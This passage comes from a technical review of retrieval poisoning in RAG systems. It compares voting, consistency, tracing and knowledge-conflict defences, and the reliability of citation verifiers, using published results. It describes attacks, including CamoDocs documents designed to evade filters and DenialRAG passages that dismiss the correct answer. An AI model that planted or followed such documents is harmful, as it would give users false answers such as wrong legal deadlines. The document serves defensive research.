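A therefore still wins if any two passages are corrupted, whatever they contain, but might not if three are. In general, a lead of d votes survives c corrupted passages if 2c is less than d, because each switched vote narrows the lead by two.

Real answers are harder to count, since "21 days" and "three weeks after the end of the tenancy" are different strings. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which counts keywords instead. The model answers from each passage separately. The software discards the abstentions, extracts keywords from the other answers and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes the final answer from the keywords that reach a threshold,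 which is the smaller of a fixed number and a fixed share of the answers that did not abstain. A second version combines next-word probabilities across passages instead.

The guarantee follows from the counting, because an attacker who controls c passages can change the count of any keyword by at most c. If c is below the threshold, a word that occurs only in planted passages cannot survive. Keywords far enough above the threshold will survive whatever the attacker does, and those close to it may or may not. For a given question, the researchers work through the possible sets of surviving keywords and take the worst resulting answer. If even that answer is correct, no attack on c passages can make the system get the question wrong. The guarantee holds however the attacker writes the documents, which is not true of any filter. But it covers only a stated number of corrupted passages, and only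 questions on which enough clean passages agree.

Zhou and colleagues compared RobustRAG with their own system. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages:

| | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, 1 planted | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| Attack success, 2 planted | 93% | 46% | 1% |
| Attack success, 3 planted | 97% | 63% | 1% |
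| Attack success, 5 planted | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Accuracy with no attack | 71% | 61% | 82% |

RobustRAG fails more often as planted passages outnumber clean ones, as expected of a method that relies on voting. In the row for five planted passages, TrustRAG had no clean passage to compare them with, so its 83% accuracy must have come largely from what Llama had learned in training. RobustRAG also made 11 model calls per question and took about 12 times as long as ordinary RAG.

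Voting has another weakness when only one passage holds the answer. Suppose the statute gives the correct deadline, "21 days", and the other nine retrieved passages are leaflets on related matters that give no deadline. If the system requires two votes, it discards the correct answer. If it accepts one vote because the other nine passages gave no deadline, it keeps "21 days", but it would also accept "90 days" from a single planted page. No rule that only counts votes can accept the statute and reject the planted page.

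Accuracy also falls on questions that combine facts from several passages, since no single passage answers them. On HotpotQA, which consists of such questions, GPT-4o's accuracy without an attack fell from 82% with ordinary RAG to 54% with RobustRAG, below the 64% it scored with no documents.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) adds information about the sources, such as their search rank. It looks for the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other, favouring more reliable documents. If three official pages give a deadline of 21 days and two planted pages give 90, the official pages form the larger consistent set. A document that contradicts none of the others stays in, so a leaflet on photographing the flat is kept even if it doesn't mention the deadline. The method has a guarantee against a limited number of corrupted documents. Finding the largest set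 becomes slow when there are many documents, so the method then samples small groups, weighted by reliability, and combines the results.

The statute would also have a better chance against a single planted page here, provided it ranked higher. But an attacker can influence a ranking based only on resemblance to the question. A stored record that one page came from the legislature and the other from an unknown site is much harder to fake.

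### Planted documents that evade the defences

Defences look strongest against attacks that predate them. Jung and colleagues designed the CamoDocs attack to avoid the signs that filters detect. The attacker knows the target question and its correct answer, has no access to the victim's models, and plants ten documents per question. These documents don't repeat the question, and their embeddings are spread out to avoid a tight cluster.

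The researchers tested CamoDocs and PoisonedRAG against seven defences, with ten planted documents each. These are some of the attack success rates with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, HotpotQA | CamoDocs, HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | CamoDocs, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove passages that repeat the question | 7.6% | 75.2% | 7.1% | 40.4% |
| Model judge | 60.0% | 71.2% | 58.4% | 35.7% |
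| RobustRAG | 52.9% | 53.1% | 41.1% | 25.3% |
| TrustRAG | 8.2% | 29.1% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| Average over all seven | 43.9% | 60.8% | 41.9% | 31.6% |

The simplest defence stops PoisonedRAG almost completely but does little against CamoDocs. That defence should remove every PoisonedRAG document, so the remaining attack success rate of about 7% probably comes from the model giving the attacker's answer by its own mistake. If about 7% is the lowest achievable rate, TrustRAG nearly neutralised CamoDocs on Natural Questions but not on HotpotQA.

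CamoDocs succeeded less often on average than PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions and a third dataset, MS-MARCO, because documents that don't repeat the question are less likely to be retrieved. Its advantage is that no single defence tested stopped it on every dataset. Newer commercial models were also vulnerable. On HotpotQA, its average success rate over the seven defences was 61.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

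The sample document that Jung and colleagues print is garbled English even after a step meant to make it more readable, whereas MIRAGE's documents read naturally. An operator who reviews new documents would probably catch the garbled kind just by reading them, but would probably have to check the facts to catch documents like MIRAGE's.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Some planted documents will get through, so an operator also needs a way to find them afterwards. If a tenant reports that the chatbot said "90 days", deleting that answer is not enough, because the page it came from will mislead the next tenant.

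Tracing depends on records the system made before anything went wrong. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) have the system log the question, the answer and the exact text of every passage the model read. When somebody flags an answer, their tool, RAGCharacter, finds suspicious text in those passages, masks it and reruns the model on the rest. If masking one sentence makes "90 days" disappear, that sentence probably caused the error. The tool needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial models.

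Cui and Liu trace errors to a stretch of text because a planted sentence may sit in an otherwise accurate passage, and deleting the whole passage would also remove the accurate text. But the method has to start from a flagged answer, and a tenant who believes "90 days" won't report it. Masking also shows only that the answer depended on the sentence. It would identify the sentence in the old leaflet too, so the operator would still need the record of origin to tell an outdated page from a planted one.

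*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a tool that searches for the attacker's answer before the chatbot replies. TRACE computes which words in each passage most strongly push the model towards answering, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several passages. This requires access to the model's internals. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all of the six open models tested. With Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics, an earlier tool that works backwards from a known wrong answer.

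Accurate passages that agree also repeat the same answer, so TRACE can mistake them for an attack. At a more balanced setting, it raised false alarms on about 13% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 39% on 17 questions where at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, and in most of those alarms TRACE flagged the correct answer as suspicious. If four official pages all gave "21 days" as the answer to the tenant's question, TRACE might report an attack. It would probably miss a single planted document of the kind MIRAGE uses, because the false answer would appear in only one passage.

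## When the documents and the model's own knowledge disagree

If every passage the retriever returns is false, comparing them with one another won't expose the error, but the system can also compare them with what the model learned in training. TrustRAG uses that knowledge in its second stage, whereas the closed-book rule forbids it and context-aware decoding weakens its influence on every word. An operator therefore has to decide whether to follow the passage or the model's own knowledge when a passage gives 90 days and the model would otherwise answer 21.

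### Which side is right

| Who is right | Example | Following the documents | Following the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents | The statute gives 21 days, and the model recalls 30. | Right | Wrong |
| The model | A planted article gives 90 days, and the model recalls 21. | Wrong | Right |
| Neither | The old leaflet gives 14 days, and the model recalls 30. | Wrong | Wrong |

If the document and the model are both wrong, only abstaining or searching again can help. If one of them is right, it could be either, so always trusting the same source gives the right answer in only one of those two cases. The system cannot tell which of the three cases it faces just because the two figures differ.

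An operator can't decide whether to follow the documents just by counting how often they are right, because attackers choose which questions to target. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator reviews 1,000 conflicts and finds that 950 come from outdated knowledge in the model and 50 from planted text. Following the documents is then right 95% of the time, but it is wrong on all 50 questions the attacker chose, and these are likely to be questions where a false answer benefits the attacker. The share of planted text will also rise above 5% if the attacker finds that planted pages work and adds more.

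Now suppose another system weighs the documents against the model's own knowledge. It accepts the documents in 90% of the 950 cases and rejects them in 80% of the 50. It makes 95 + 10 = 105 errors, compared with 50 for the system that always follows the documents. But if an error caused by planted text does L times as much harm as an ordinary one, the total harm is 95 + 10L for the system that weighs both and 50L for the one that always follows the documents. The first is then better once L exceeds about 2.4. L would be far higher for a chatbot that tells customers which bank account to pay.

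Ordinary web searches produce a more even split than 950 to 50. For *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) took about 1,000 questions from four datasets, retrieved ten web passages for each with Google Search, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer with and without them. For 19.2% of the questions, one of the two answers was right and the other wrong. The model's own knowledge was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the passages in 52.6%. Retrieval therefore corrected only slightly more answers than it spoiled, raising accuracy from 54.5% to 55.5%. A system that always chose the right answer in these conflicts would have reached about 65%.

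Whether retrieval helps depends on how well known the facts are. It lowered Claude's accuracy from 82.0% to 76.7% on TriviaQA, which covers widely known facts, but raised it from 29.8% to 36.0% on PopQA, which covers obscure ones. All four datasets contain public facts, and the researchers did not plant any conflicts. If the documents were a company's internal handbook, they would be right far more often when they disagreed with the model.

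### How models respond to false passages

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) examined questions that a model could already answer. Without passages, GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 49. Both models then answered again with three passages. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama had written the false ones to contradict the right answer. The prompt included an instruction to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted, which is looser than a closed-book rule.

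| Passages | GPT-4o: correct answers lost | Llama 3.1 8B: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Three true | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two true, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One true, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

With only false passages, both models gave up more than half of their correct answers. In one example, a model changed its answer for the number of neurons in the human brain from 86 billion to 97 billion. But false content explains only part of the loss, as the first row shows. GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers with true passages and 42 with false ones. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically retrieved Wikipedia extracts were sometimes noisy or incomplete.

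Yigit-Sert also rated how assertive each wrong answer sounded, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. For both models, wrong answers based on three false passages scored about 1.6 points higher than wrong answers based on true ones. Because the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers based on true passages averaged at most about 0.4, so many of them were probably evasive rather than false. The ratings are one person's judgement of wording and don't measure the model's probabilities. But most users can judge an answer only by its wording, which here would have made the false answers more convincing.

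A strict closed-book prompt changes how the model fails. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) told a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from three retrieved passages or reply "Not enough information". Software altered the passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a "not". The software could not always find something to change, so Fasolino sorted the results by how many passages it had altered.

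| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers containing a planted value | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column covers only questions the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passages, while the other two cover all runs. Fasolino calls the first column the fooled rate, but it includes abstentions. When all three passages were false, the model abstained in 63% of runs and repeated a planted value in 15%, so most of the 72% in the first column were probably abstentions. An abstention doesn't prove that the model detected the tampering, however. In more than half of the answers that contained a planted value, the model also declined to commit, for example by quoting the false figure and then calling the evidence insufficient.

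In Fasolino's control runs, the model answered 83.7% of questions correctly without passages when allowed to use its own knowledge, compared with 77.6% from the unaltered passages. Under the strict prompt, it abstained every time it was given three true but irrelevant passages. The prompt had therefore already kept the model from using its own knowledge to reject the false passages. The study used only 37 different questions, and the 72% figure could reasonably be anywhere from 52% to 92%. A larger model may also follow the prompt less strictly, as Google warns of Gemini 3.

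Newer and larger models also followed misleading documents in a study of medical questions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. In the main test, the model read one document, which was either a web page that human assessors had labelled helpful or harmful, or a false text written by a language model. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the medical consensus when the question was neutrally worded.

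| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| False text that a model wrote from scratch | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

A helpful page raised GPT-5's score on general health questions by 17 points, and a harmful one lowered it by 38. Supplying one page would therefore help on average as long as fewer than about 31% of pages were harmful. For GPT-4.1, which did better without documents, the limit is about 15%. Both limits are rough because the scores without documents come from 27 questions. They also don't account for an attacker who can ensure that the model reads a false text on a chosen question.

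Both models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers paid more attention to the pandemic when training models to resist misinformation. Differences between the web pages in the two collections might explain part of the gap, but the gap also appears with texts that a model wrote from scratch. Stronger knowledge probably gives some protection, although GPT-5 still agreed with the consensus in fewer than a third of cases after reading one of these model-written texts.

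When GPT-4.1 received ten passages, its answer usually followed the majority. With eight helpful passages and two false ones, it agreed with the consensus almost every time. With two helpful passages and eight from false texts written from scratch, it agreed with the consensus in only about 4% of general-health cases, even when the wording of the question hinted at the right answer. When a reranker chose the ten passages, more than nine on average were false, partly because false texts made up nearly 80% of the collection.

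### Why a planted claim passes a citation check

A citation check would probably accept many of these wrong answers, just as it would accept "14 days" from the old leaflet. A better verifier would not fix this, because the planted article does support "90 days".

Some verifiers, such as those in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) and *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026), deliberately don't check whether a claim is true. Identifying which passage influenced an answer doesn't establish whether the answer is true either. *RAGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to the filter of the same name by Cheng and colleagues, points out that a true passage and a planted one can both be highly important to an answer.

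An earlier version of Fasolino's study counted an answer as unsupported if fewer than 30% of its words appeared in the passages the model had read. Among answers that did not abstain, the unsupported share fell, though not steadily, from 33.1% at the lowest level of tampering to 25.4% at the highest. Tampering therefore seemed to make the answers better supported. Fasolino has withdrawn that conclusion, partly because an answer that copies altered text automatically matches it.

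Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tested whether an entailment model could detect tampering. Their main run had 100 samples, of which about 15 had an altered source document. Used alone, the entailment check flagged none of the 15. The full system combines it with other signals in a trust score:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how well the passages support the answer, C measures how well they agree with one another, and P measures how likely they are to be poisoned. The system treats a result as untrustworthy when T is below 0.5, and it lowers T further if P exceeds 0.7.

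An answer scores higher on the first term when it repeats a planted claim. When the researchers replaced names and numbers inside documents, P averaged about 0.32. If the answer matches the altered passage perfectly, F = 1 and T is at least 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.57, which passes even if the passages contradict one another completely and C is zero. In separate runs for each kind of tampering, the full system caught every inserted instruction but none of the replaced names and numbers.

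Giri and colleagues measured whether the system detected altered documents, not whether its answers repeated the false claims. A direct test would take answers known to repeat a planted claim and count how many a citation check accepts. By the definition of support, the check should accept all of them except those the verifier misjudges.

### Astute RAG

Astute RAG, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, treats the model's knowledge as one more source. It works as follows:

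1. The model writes a short passage from memory about the question. It may write nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. The software adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or retrieval.
3. The model groups passages that agree, separates groups that conflict and discards irrelevant material.
4. It proposes an answer from each group and picks the most reliable, considering the sources, how many passages agree and how thorough they are. The summary in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) also lists the model's own confidence in each answer.

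The default version does the last two steps in a single call. In an example from the paper, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's memory passage and some of the retrieved material named Zachary Levi, but four retrieved passages named Jason Lee. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee. Retrieved passages can therefore outweigh the model's memory. In the tenant's case, a recalled "21 days" would be evidence against the planted "90 days", alongside the statute if the retriever had found it.

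On the roughly 1,000 questions described earlier, Astute RAG raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy to 61.7%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary RAG. When the documents and the model's own knowledge conflicted, it chose the correct one about 80% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' worst-case test, where every passage was unhelpful, ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below the model answering without documents, while Astute RAG scored almost as well as the model alone.

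Astute RAG conflicts with two other guardrails. The closed-book rule forbids the passage the model writes from memory, and a citation check should reject any answer that only this passage supports. An operator who combined Astute RAG with these guardrails would block the answers in which the method had corrected the documents.

A compromise is to use the model's own knowledge to block an answer but never to supply one. If the documents gave "90 days" and the model's own knowledge gave 21, the chatbot would refer the tenant to an adviser, and everything it did tell tenants would still come from the documents. The drawback is false refusals. In the invented example of 1,000 conflicts, this policy would block all 50 planted answers but also withhold 950 correct ones.

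### DenialRAG and the test of five defences

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tested Astute RAG and four other defences against an attacker who can plant one document of up to 100 words. In their own attack, the document names the correct answer and dismisses it as a mistake. They also ran four earlier attacks. Each test used 100 questions that the system answered correctly when nobody attacked it, and the model read five passages. Besides TrustRAG and RobustRAG, the defences included rewriting the question before retrieval and InstructRAG, which tells the model to judge the passages critically. These are the success rates of the DenialRAG attack on Natural Questions:

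| Model | No defence | Rewritten question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 78% | 86% | 53% | 17% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 72% | 81% | 50% | 18% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 76% | 46% | 48% | 12% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 64% | 18% | 41% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 55% | 19% | 36% | 15% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60% | 52% | 28% | 26% | 8% | 62% |

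Astute RAG gave the best protection of all with GPT-5.2 and none with DeepSeek-V4-flash. Wang and colleagues warn that it needs a capable model, but capability doesn't fully explain these results, since the method worked better with GPT-4o mini than with the newer GPT-5-mini. An operator would have to retest it after changing models. The scoring may also exaggerate some failures, because it counts an attack as successful whenever the false answer appears in the reply, even if the model rejects it.

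RobustRAG had the lowest rate with every model except GPT-5.2. But the table doesn't show how often the defences still gave the right answer, and a system that refused every question would score 0%. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examines whether defended systems still answer correctly. Without a defence, a judge model confirmed 87 of 200 HotpotQA answers as correct. With an adapted version of TrustRAG, it confirmed only 20 of those 87 and found 5 wrong, apparently leaving the other 62 without a clear verdict.

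CorruptRAG-AK, an earlier attack that presents the false answer as newer information, held up best against stronger models. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared four cheaper models with four more advanced ones, all without defences. Averaged over three datasets, DenialRAG's success rate fell from 83.5% on the cheaper models to 53.2% on the advanced ones, while CorruptRAG-AK's fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%. With GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded 76% of the time and DenialRAG 44%. A model may have learned the correct answer in training, but that knowledge can't show whether the answer has changed since.

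With Astute RAG, GPT-5.2 repeated only 4% of these false updates on Natural Questions. This is weak evidence for consulting the model's knowledge, because every update in the test was false and a model that rejected all new information would have done even better.

### Questions that the model's knowledge cannot check

The model has no knowledge of private documents, such as the tenant's contract or a company's unpublished policy. Astute RAG lets the model write no memory passage in such cases, but the method can then only compare the documents with one another. The model's disagreement with a passage about obscure public facts would be weak evidence against it, since Claude answered only 29.8% of the PopQA questions correctly without documents. The model's memory may also contain the same error as the false page. GPT-4o got 26 of Yigit-Sert's 100 questions about misconceptions wrong without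 documents.

Recent changes are the hardest case, because the model's memory contradicts a document that is correct. Suppose that after the model's training ends, the legislature really does extend the deadline to 90 days. A chatbot that relied on its memory would reject the new statute along with any planted article.

Let u be the share of true updates that a system accepts and v the share of false updates that it rejects. If true and false updates look equally convincing, and the model knows nothing about events after its training, a system that uses only their text and its own memory has no basis for treating them differently. It will accept false updates as often as true ones, so 1 − v = u, or

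u + v = 1

Such a system can accept every update, reject every update or do something in between, but it will reject the same share of true updates as false ones. The hypothetical system that accepted 90% of true documents and rejected 80% of planted ones has u + v = 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. On recent facts, it could reach 1.7 only with further evidence, such as a record showing that one page came from the legislature.

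An experiment could settle much of the dispute by measuring u and v together, which none of these studies does. Researchers would collect facts that changed after a model's training, pair each true update with a false one in the same style, and add facts that had not changed. Current models would answer questions about these facts using a closed-book prompt, Astute RAG and a voting method, each with and without a record of every document's origin. The researchers would count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for true and false documents.

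If consulting the model's memory raised u + v well above its value under the closed-book prompt, as it probably would for facts that have not changed, the closed-book rule would be giving up useful protection. If u + v stayed near 1 on recent facts unless the system could see where each document came from, the operator would do better to have the model follow the documents on those questions and focus on controlling which ones enter the collection.

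## How reliable the automatic checkers are

Controlling which documents enter the collection doesn't ensure that answers follow from them. Most systems use a verifier to check this. An operator who lets the verifier deliver or block answers without human review needs to know how often it passes unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones.

### One set of answers, five verifiers

Goo and colleagues ran five verifiers over the same cited answers. Four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families wrote these answers to questions that draw on several scientific papers. The models ran inside OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that answer from the research literature, and also on their own. The verifiers were AttrScore, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to judge citations; DeBERTa, a small entailment model; OpenScholar's judge; RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG; and GPT-4o.

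The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier, AttrScore, to about 18% with the strictest, DeBERTa. The 3% comes from the bare setup, so the two figures don't cover quite the same answers. For any one set of answers, the strictest verifier's rate was three to six times the most lenient one's. A published rate of unsupported citations therefore means little unless the reader knows which verifier produced it. Cutting every passage off after a fixed length also inflates the rate severalfold, because the supporting sentence may come after the cutoff.

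Three of the verifiers also judged the same 300 citations one by one. Goo and colleagues measured how far two verifiers, A and B, agree on what to flag:

agreement = 2 × (flagged by both) / (flagged by A + flagged by B)

The published percentages imply these counts:

| Pair | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
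| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The last column shows what the agreement would be if the stricter verifier had also flagged every citation that the more lenient one flagged. DeBERTa flagged nine of AttrScore's thirteen, so those two differ mostly in strictness. GPT-4o flagged only five of the thirteen, although it flagged more citations overall, so it and AttrScore disagree about which citations are bad. Because the counts are small, the agreement between GPT-4o and AttrScore could reasonably be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.50. Agreement on which citations to pass was much higher, at 0.90 to 0.96, but that is easy to reach when all the verifiers pass most citations.

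### What a lenient or strict verifier does to users

To find out which verifiers were right, Goo and colleagues tested them on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with human labels. Recall is the share of supported citations that a verifier passes, and specificity is the share of unsupported ones it flags. AttrScore had a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.54, while DeBERTa had 0.25 and 0.97. The other three fell in between, with GPT-4o (0.46 and 0.92) closer to DeBERTa.

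Suppose a housing charity's chatbot produces 100 citations, of which 80 support their claims and 20 don't. At those rates, the two verifiers would sort them roughly like this:

| | AttrScore | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, passed | 72 | 20 |
| Supported, flagged | 8 | 60 |
| Unsupported, flagged | 11 | 19 |
| Unsupported, passed | 9 | 1 |

If the software removed every claim that AttrScore flagged, tenants would see 81 claims, and about one in nine would be unsupported, compared with one in five without a check. If it removed every claim that DeBERTa flagged, nearly all the remaining claims would be supported, but tenants would lose three quarters of the supported claims. If the software showed warnings instead of removing claims, only about 24% of DeBERTa's warnings would be correct. Under Abbas and colleagues' rule, such warnings are worthwhile only if a missed error does more than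 three times as much harm as a needless warning.

These rates don't carry over reliably to other text. DeBERTa passed only a quarter of the supported claims on SciFact, yet it passed 82% of the 300 citations from working systems. Unless it passes unsupported citations more readily than supported ones, its recall on those citations must have been at least 82%. Goo and colleagues attribute much of its high unsupported rate to its low recall on SciFact, but its recall on the 300 citations was evidently far higher, so their test can't show how much of the 18% was false alarms.

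Much of the difference between verifiers comes from their thresholds. AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o all give a score as well as a verdict, and each scored a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one 87% to 90% of the time. If an operator set their thresholds to catch the same share of errors, all three would flag about the same number of sound citations. Goo and colleagues therefore chose AttrScore, which is cheap to run locally. At its usual threshold it is a weak filter, passing 94% of supported claims but also 52% of unsupported ones on 802 further SciFact pairs.

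### A flagging rule with a guarantee

Goo and colleagues then replaced AttrScore's usual threshold with one chosen by conformal prediction, using the rank argument described earlier for wrong answers. The system handles each citation in three steps:

1. AttrScore scores how well the cited passage supports the claim.
2. If the score is too low, BM25 proposes another of the supplied passages, and AttrScore checks that one. If it passes, the software moves the citation to it.
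3. Otherwise the software marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence for a person to review.

In answers from working systems, moving the citation seldom helped, because no supplied passage supported most of the claims that were genuinely wrong.

Setting the threshold required citations known to be unsupported. The researchers made 1,375 from QASA, a dataset of questions about research papers, by pairing each answer with a different passage from the same paper. A threshold set to catch 90% of these errors caught 90% of new ones on average. It flagged about 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's, which kept the workload low.

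These errors were easy to catch, however. A passage from elsewhere in a paper usually has little to do with the claim, just as the leaflet on photographing the flat has little to do with a deadline. SciFact has 71 harder cases, in which the passage is on topic but does not support the claim, as when the chatbot writes "30 days" and cites the old leaflet that gives 14. AttrScore gave the easy errors an average score of 0.20 and the hard ones 0.50, so many of the hard ones escaped:

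| Flag scores up to | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 0.63 | 98% | 61% |
| 0.83 | at least 98% | 90% |

The 37% is based on only 71 hard cases, so the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 26% to 48%. Goo and colleagues consider these cases close to the worst an operator would meet, so the catch rate in practice should fall between the rates in the two columns.

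Recalibrating on the hard cases raised the threshold to 0.83 and restored the 90% catch rate, but the system then flagged about 46% of the citations from working systems. A threshold that high flags many sound citations because the supported claims in SciFact also score 0.83 on average. The researchers appear to have chosen the threshold and measured its catch rate on the same 71 cases, so the restored 90% isn't an independent test, though the method is mathematically guaranteed to reach that rate on new errors of the same kind.

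For a new system, they recommend labelling at least 200 of its flagged citations and recalibrating on those. But the verifier flags citations with low scores, so a threshold based on them would again miss the errors that score well. A random sample avoids this bias but needs more labels, about 4,000 to find 200 unsupported citations if 5% of citations are unsupported.

Some hard-to-detect errors differ from a supported claim by only a word. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) introduces a test in which the citation is real and on topic, but the claim is worded more strongly than the passage justifies. For example, the statute might say that a landlord who misses a deadline "may" owe the tenant compensation, and the chatbot might write "will".

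### Scores on the benchmarks

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets of claims and evidence, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. It scores verifiers by macro-F1, which averages the separate scores for the two classes. After further training on the task, GPT-3.5 scored about 78% on new examples from its training datasets and 82% on the other datasets. GPT-4 without such training did no better.

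GPT-4 accepted fewer unsupported claims when it reasoned in writing before giving its verdict. On questions put to AI search engines, the share it accepted fell from about 66% to 39%. The researchers also examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. About two thirds came from overlooking details such as numbers and events, or from failing to draw a needed inference. Another 27% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page while the model had only an extract, so those errors reflect the labels as much as the verifier. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) cites a comparison across 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous labels substantially changed the ranking of verifiers.

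*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a larger collection, and a small verifier also called MiniCheck. GPT-4 wrote most of the new training data. For each fact in a claim, it wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, then a document containing both. Removing one of the sentences produced a document that no longer supported the claim. The 770-million-parameter model trained this way matched GPT-4's accuracy at about a four-hundredth of the cost.

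The benchmark now has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, so a verifier that passes everything gets 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.5% for a system that combines three models, matching the best entry on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The top five published systems were within about a point of one another. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, but they released its verdict on every claim, so others can check the score.

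| GauntletScore on | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 datasets, average | 81.9% | 77.2% |
| RAGTruth (answers and summaries written from supplied text) | 84.9% | 90.8% |
| ExpertQA (specialists' questions) | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| AggreFact-CNN (summaries of news articles) | 95.0% | 57.9% |

One of the best available verifiers misses nearly a quarter of unsupported claims on average and rejects almost a fifth of supported ones. Results are better on RAGTruth, which is probably the closest of these benchmarks to the tenant's chatbot. On ExpertQA, all the leading systems score about 60%, not far above chance.

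A more powerful general model doesn't remove the problem. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave 495 LLM-AggreFact claims to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and to Jev, a model that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. The models' balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.8% and 73.3%, although Astra cost 187 times as much. An operator who compared only these scores would miss a difference in the errors that tenants would notice. Astra passed 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev 23%, while the published counts imply that Astra rejected 27% of the supported claims and Jev 18%.

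A higher setting for reasoning effort raised Astra's score by only 0.3 points. But Astra was prompted not to write out its reasoning, and it did very little reasoning internally either. Written reasoning helped GPT-4 a lot in the tests by Li and colleagues, so Astra might do better if it could reason at length.

### A passage that supports the claim but played no part in it

All these scores concern whether a passage supports a claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the claim, and influenced what the model wrote. If the chatbot produces "21 days" from its training and then finds the statute to cite, the citation is correct but not faithful. A verifier that reads only the claim and the passage cannot detect this, because the output looks the same either way.

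Their experiment looked for citations chosen by matching words. Command R+, a model built for RAG, answered questions from Natural Questions with five passages each. The researchers took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to other documents without any context. They then ran the questions again. In 63% to 70% of cases the model repeated the phrase, and they counted how often it now cited the altered document for it:

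- 12% when the document was a random one
- 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but never cited it
- 55% when the model had cited the document for something else

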